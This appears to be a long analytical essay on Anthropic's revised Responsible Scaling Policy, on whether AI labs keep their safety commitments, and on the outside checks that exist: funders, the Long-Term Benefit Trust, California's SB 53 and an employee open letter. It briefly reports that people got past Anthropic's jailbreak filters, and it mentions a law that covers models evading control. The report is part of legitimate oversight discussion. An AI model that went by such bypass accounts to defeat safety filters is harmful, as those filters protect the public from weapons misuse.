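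Much therefore depends on which models count as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably responsible for doubling the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't meet the second test if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it also postpones external review and any duty to delay. Anthropic itself decides when the threshold has been reached.

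The other revisions have strengthened the policy in some places and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review, and stated more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it likes. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

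### Tied to the mast

Habryka mainly objects to how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They also told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand government-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He answered that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. By his account, people told him he must be bad at thinking about cybersecurity.

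These are recollections, like those about the frontier, but some of the evidence is in writing. In 2023 someone criticised the RSP online for not making clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher, replied that the critic obviously hadn't read it. He quoted the sentence about pausing, called the conditions "very clear", and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". He also cited Anthropic's commitment that, by the time it reached ASL-3, it would set conditions for stopping after that level, a commitment it dropped a year later.

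Hubinger defended himself in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He said he had been rebutting a claim that the policy didn't state its lines clearly, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. He added that he had always thought RSPs would work mainly by turning into regulation, and that because this now looked very unlikely, people should expect less of RSPs.

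Habryka replied with an analogy. Suppose LessWrong told a worried user that its privacy policy clearly committed it never to share private messages, and scolded the user for not reading the policy. If LessWrong then used a clause allowing changes to the policy and sent the messages to strangers a week later, it could hardly defend itself by saying it had only been describing the text. Habryka also pointed out that he and Hubinger had set up a prediction market on whether the RSP would ever make Anthropic pause, with no exception for Anthropic rewriting the RSP. By April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

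Hubinger's reading of the exchange is possible, but Habryka's is better. The critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and the honest answer was "under these conditions, unless we change them". Hubinger answered as if the conditions were fixed. He may well have believed they were, in which case he wasn't being dishonest. But then a senior employee had misjudged how firm his own company's promise was, and outsiders had little chance of judging it correctly.

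Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to drop the policy. He calls it "obviously unworkable" given what the company is trying to do, and says Anthropic should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling, but not because of the RSP, since a company that paused over an ill-judged promise would just look as if it had sabotaged itself. He still wants it held accountable for breaking the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release something the old rules forbade. But he thinks it should stop using "committed" for things it merely intends to do.

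Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He thinks version 3 is an improvement and that critics are taking Hubinger's comments out of context. But he said that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those who had acted poorly. He also accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more.

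### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped invent RSPs in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. He says he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year and wishes it had come sooner.

Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that getting one company to pause on its own was never a core goal. He wanted responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for cases where careless competitors raced ahead. Even Habryka says Karnofsky has been consistent about this. Karnofsky admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably committed itself, "and Anthropic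 is responsible for that".

Karnofsky then argues that rigid promises misdirect effort. The ASL-3 goal for jailbreaks worked well because it was ambitious but achievable. Many departments had to cooperate on filters that annoyed customers, and they did so because the company had publicly committed to the goal. The security goal had mixed results, since it drew attention to protecting the weights, perhaps away from dull but useful work on ordinary security. The next levels were hopeless because they implied protecting the weights against governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that they would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do it in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or something about as drastic. With a target like that, staff could only try long shots or make small improvements.

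The old policy also distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would do it enormous harm. Karnofsky felt great pressure to find that models hadn't crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wants people to be able to report bad news without shutting down the company.

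His last argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can't make a convincing case that a model's risk is either low or high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive research, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects future models to spend a long time in that zone. A company that paused there would seem to be crying wolf, and its competitors would see a chance to raise money and hire. He thinks a unilateral pause might be right some day, but doesn't trust anyone to specify the circumstances in advance.

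The LessWrong commenter aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If the threat of a pause tempts a company to understate its risks, aysja argued, that's a reason to doubt that it can govern itself, and Anthropic had responded by removing the threat. aysja also argued that if nobody can measure the danger, no lab knows whether it is acting safely, and that this is not a reason to give up the limits that would stop it. Karnofsky replied that he had meant ordinary psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that a stricter policy isn't always less reckless. Another commenter objected to his treating the lack of political will as a given when Dario Amodei had spent years publicly dismissing the idea of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

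Karnofsky makes a good case that the old policy was badly designed, and his point about risk assessment is especially hard to dismiss. He is much less convincing on whether Anthropic misled people. He said he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it, but Thomas's admission and Hubinger's comments are fairly specific. Anthropic itself goes further than he does, and now says the old policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

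Anthropic's timing is also open to criticism. Thomas says that staff were discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025. That May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the RSP "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That remained the policy until the board approved a replacement, but Anthropic could have told people who were deciding whether to work there that its central promise was under review.

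### Do labs always renege?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, said he had never trusted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. As far as he could recall, whenever an AI company promises to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with the promise of an ethics board. Yudkowsky said Hassabis kept his word, though Google did not.

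The ASL-3 safeguards are a counterexample to Yudkowsky's "every single time." Anthropic said in 2023 that it would have them in place when its models needed them, and in 2025 it did, although this took considerable staff time and annoyed customers. Habryka cited a demonstration in which someone got past the filters with little effort, but it involved a chemical weapon, and the filters covered only biological ones. One of the people behind it acknowledged the mistake, then said they had later beaten the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed the vulnerability. So Anthropic kept its promise on jailbreaks, and kept the one on security after narrowing it. Yudkowsky is right about the pause, the most demanding promise, although Anthropic abandoned it before having to act on it.

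Anthropic has also met some of its newer, softer goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals lead to results, though Anthropic assessed its own work and the goal didn't require it to delay a model.

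Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in its confrontation with the US Department of War. He distinguishes this from a promise, and has much more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that says it will later. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), he still credited it with bold stands at substantial cost, and still called it "a frustrating company". The confrontation is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for a principle. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which was about promises to act later.

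On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, a decision that is harder for cynics to explain. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The RSP may have played some part, since Anthropic had activated an unspecified portion of it earlier that month, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model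 to help build better ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A six-week delay is not very long, and its cost is hard to see so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

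## Who could hold AI labs to their word, and how independent are they?

When a lab promises something, critics of OpenAI and Anthropic want wording specific enough that outsiders could catch the lab breaking the promise, notice of every change, evidence that the lab is complying, and someone outside the lab who can check.

On his site AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a lab should announce its safety measures, show that it is carrying them out, and distinguish its plans from its binding commitments. If a measure would be burdensome and useless for one lab to take alone, the lab can promise to take it once all its rivals do, and explain what assurance it would accept from them. This would answer part of Karnofsky's case against rigid promises, because no lab would have to pause while careless competitors carried on.

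It is hard to hold a lab to an agreement whose text is unpublished. At a summit on AI safety in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to test new models before release. Neither side ever published the terms. Critics later accused labs of breaking the agreement, and the labs didn't deny that there had been one. But one sceptic thought they might have agreed to nothing more than the summit's own session on testing. Nobody could show a breach without a text, because nobody could say which models the agreement covered, how much access the testers should have had or how early.

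Fifteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each company, they searched only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed that the answer was yes, and 0 otherwise.

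The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on the three questions about protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. That average implies that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) got only about half of the points available to them on those questions.

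A zero doesn't mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the signatories barely develop models. So the study can't be used to count broken promises, but it does show that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public had no way to confirm nearly half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, fit each company's business, and come with a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

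### Funders and the groups they pay for

Many of the outsiders who could check a lab work for nonprofits, and much of the money for AI safety nonprofits comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It and other large EA donors have had close ties to the labs for years:

- In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, joined OpenAI's board.
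- Three of effective altruism's largest donors invested early in Anthropic. They were Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has supplied most of Coefficient's money, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX.
- Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, once shared a house with her brother Dario, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

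In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges of Anthropic's co-founders at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation that February. Coefficient has given away $7 billion in its history, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, so the pledges are more than five times as large. Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for the new money from AI, along with OpenAI's own foundation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

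Anthropic has not always been open about these ties. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Many EAs found this hard to believe because her husband had co-founded two of the movement's best-known institutions. An Anthropic employee replied on the EA Forum that a journalist could easily make people look bad with selected quotes, but agreed that the company should be less evasive.

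One commenter in that discussion explained how the money could distort EAs' judgement. Groups that hope for some of it may go easy on Anthropic, be extra hard on OpenAI, or favour policies that suit Anthropic. They may hold back even if no donor would punish them, because they fear that one might. And once policymakers know about the money, they have reason to discount honest work too.

Abraham Rowe, who was leaving his job to start a charity, described the pressure from inside the effective altruism movement. He wrote in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026) that about six months before FTX collapsed, he had drafted but never published a warning about what its money was doing to the movement. He now had the same feeling. He didn't suspect Anthropic of fraud, and thought the new money would probably do good. But people kept offering him highly paid jobs with no clear benefit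 to the world, and many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. He admitted he didn't know how well calibrated these feelings were.

In the comments, Ben West said he knew of few people whom AI money had corrupted. The people usually cited seemed to him to have held unusual views or wanted to make a profit from the start. Another commenter, calebp, replied that thoughtful people corrupted by money would still have reasons that were hard to dismiss, so West's standard of evidence might miss most cases. calebp is right, so nobody can settle the question by listening to people explain themselves. It would be better to look at which grants the funders made and which they refused.

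There isn't much evidence that a stake in Anthropic has influenced the grants made by Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy). Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She could be right, but a funder with no stake in Anthropic might also turn down PauseAI because it disagreed with the strategy. Oliver Habryka once guessed that Open Philanthropy would mind a grantee telling Anthropic to stop, but wouldn't mind one who mixed criticism with praise. He called this speculation, and his own organisation couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money.

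Disclosing funding ties only helps readers discount what they read, and doesn't remove anyone's reason to stay quiet. Still, the funders' defenders can fairly point to criticism that the funders have paid for. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which printed Elmore's accusation and disclosed the funding in the same article. Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, was also the source of the most damaging account of what Dario Amodei had said about the frontier. In October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged that it held a concentrated share of AI safety funding, and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

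Separating the people who choose grants from the people who hold shares, as a commenter on the EA Forum suggested, would do more. The model-testing group METR already applies a strict version of this to itself. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs, and several safety nonprofits have published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

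This will matter more as Anthropic brings in outside reviewers. Its current safety policy requires them to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer with no Anthropic stock could then still depend on donations from people who own it.

Nobody seems to have shown that these ties changed a particular grant or evaluation. Still, the conflict of interest is large enough that outsiders shouldn't rely on Coefficient's grantees alone to judge Anthropic. Any effect would be hard to see, because it would mostly consist of criticism that people never wrote and grants they never applied for.

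### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its board. The directors they choose are meant to be free to put the company's mission ahead of profit when the two conflict. This only works if shareholders can't easily take away the trustees' power, and for years outsiders couldn't tell whether shareholders could do that.

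Stein-Perlman pointed out on AI Lab Watch that Anthropic had said large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large. If Amazon and Google held enough of the shares, they might easily be able to change the trust, and the threat alone could make the trustees cautious. He called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, promise to announce any changes, and say who was on the trust and the board. He accepted that somebody should perhaps be able to step in if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. But he objected to the secrecy, and suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details private because they would look bad.

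The agreement was still private on 7 October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), described how the board worked. The trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, broke any tie, so the trust's directors couldn't outvote the others until the trust filled the empty seat.

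Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust will keep its power to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single new share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, writes that the founders can keep this vote after giving away almost all their stock. It lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained in the company that holds the share for 90 days. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

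The filing partly resolves Stein-Perlman's question. Most of Amazon's and Google's shares now carry no votes, so the two companies look less of a threat to the trust than he feared. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It is therefore a fairly good check on outside investors but a much weaker one on the people who run Anthropic, who made the assurances.

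The trustees have become more independent of effective altruism. In early 2025 there were three, and all had links to the movement, including the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. By October 2026 only Neil "Buddy" Shah remained. He chairs the trust and is a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not one for AI safety. Such trustees may be willing to stand up to a chief executive, but they will need somebody else to tell them when a safety argument is weak.

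### What California's law adds

Courts and regulators don't depend on the labs for money. Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has given the state some power to hold labs to what they publish. *Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code* requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

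AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full act, defines a large developer as one that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Because the threshold for models depends on computing power, a company that learns to build an equally dangerous model with less of it could stay outside the law.

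The company may still amend its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026 would therefore be legal as long as the company explained it. The rule would do more against quiet changes. In 2024, Anthropic dropped one of its promises and took five months to acknowledge it. A company that did the same with a material part of its framework would now be breaking the law after 30 days. It could still loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change afterwards, all within the 30 days.

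The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would cover a lab that lied about its safety tests. It probably wouldn't cover most of the assurances that upset rationalists and EAs, such as those about staying behind the frontier or exit agreements.

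Enforcement is fairly weak. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement to meet opponents' concerns. Without audits, the state has to rely heavily on what companies and their employees tell it.

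The act protects those employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not public criticism. A safety researcher with evidence of a violation is much better protected than OpenAI's departing staff were in 2024, but the law wouldn't help an engineer on another team who wanted to warn friends on LessWrong.

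Donors have not succeeded in court either. In May 2026 a judge in Oakland dismissed Elon Musk's claims that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations, after a jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise to him, and OpenAI's lawyer had argued that his money came without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026).

### What the labs' staff have asked for

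Employees know more about a lab than any outsider, and the lab can't easily replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had, though they used it to bring back Altman.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request, in the full text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that the US government back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

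*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they did not promise to do anything themselves, such as resign, refuse some kinds of work or speak out if their employer crossed a line.

Mowshowitz thought the statement was deliberately modest so that people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether to act yet. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found it too soft. He objected to phrases like "may need", and said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it at once. The statement does very little to check the labs, but both were judging it as a way to win political support, and Mowshowitz is probably right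 that a blunter text would have attracted fewer senior people.

The list of names is still useful evidence about what staff believe. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have had various reasons, but they were unwilling to put their names to a request that, in many cases, their own employers had endorsed.

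OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk going first. Stein-Perlman had proposed conditional promises for exactly this situation. Either company could have promised to slow down if the others did, and said what proof it would need from them. OpenAI said only that it hoped to contribute to the work on tools, and Anthropic said only that it supported the petition. In its October filing, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that pacing would have to be industry-wide, but five weeks later it unilaterally delayed training its next model.
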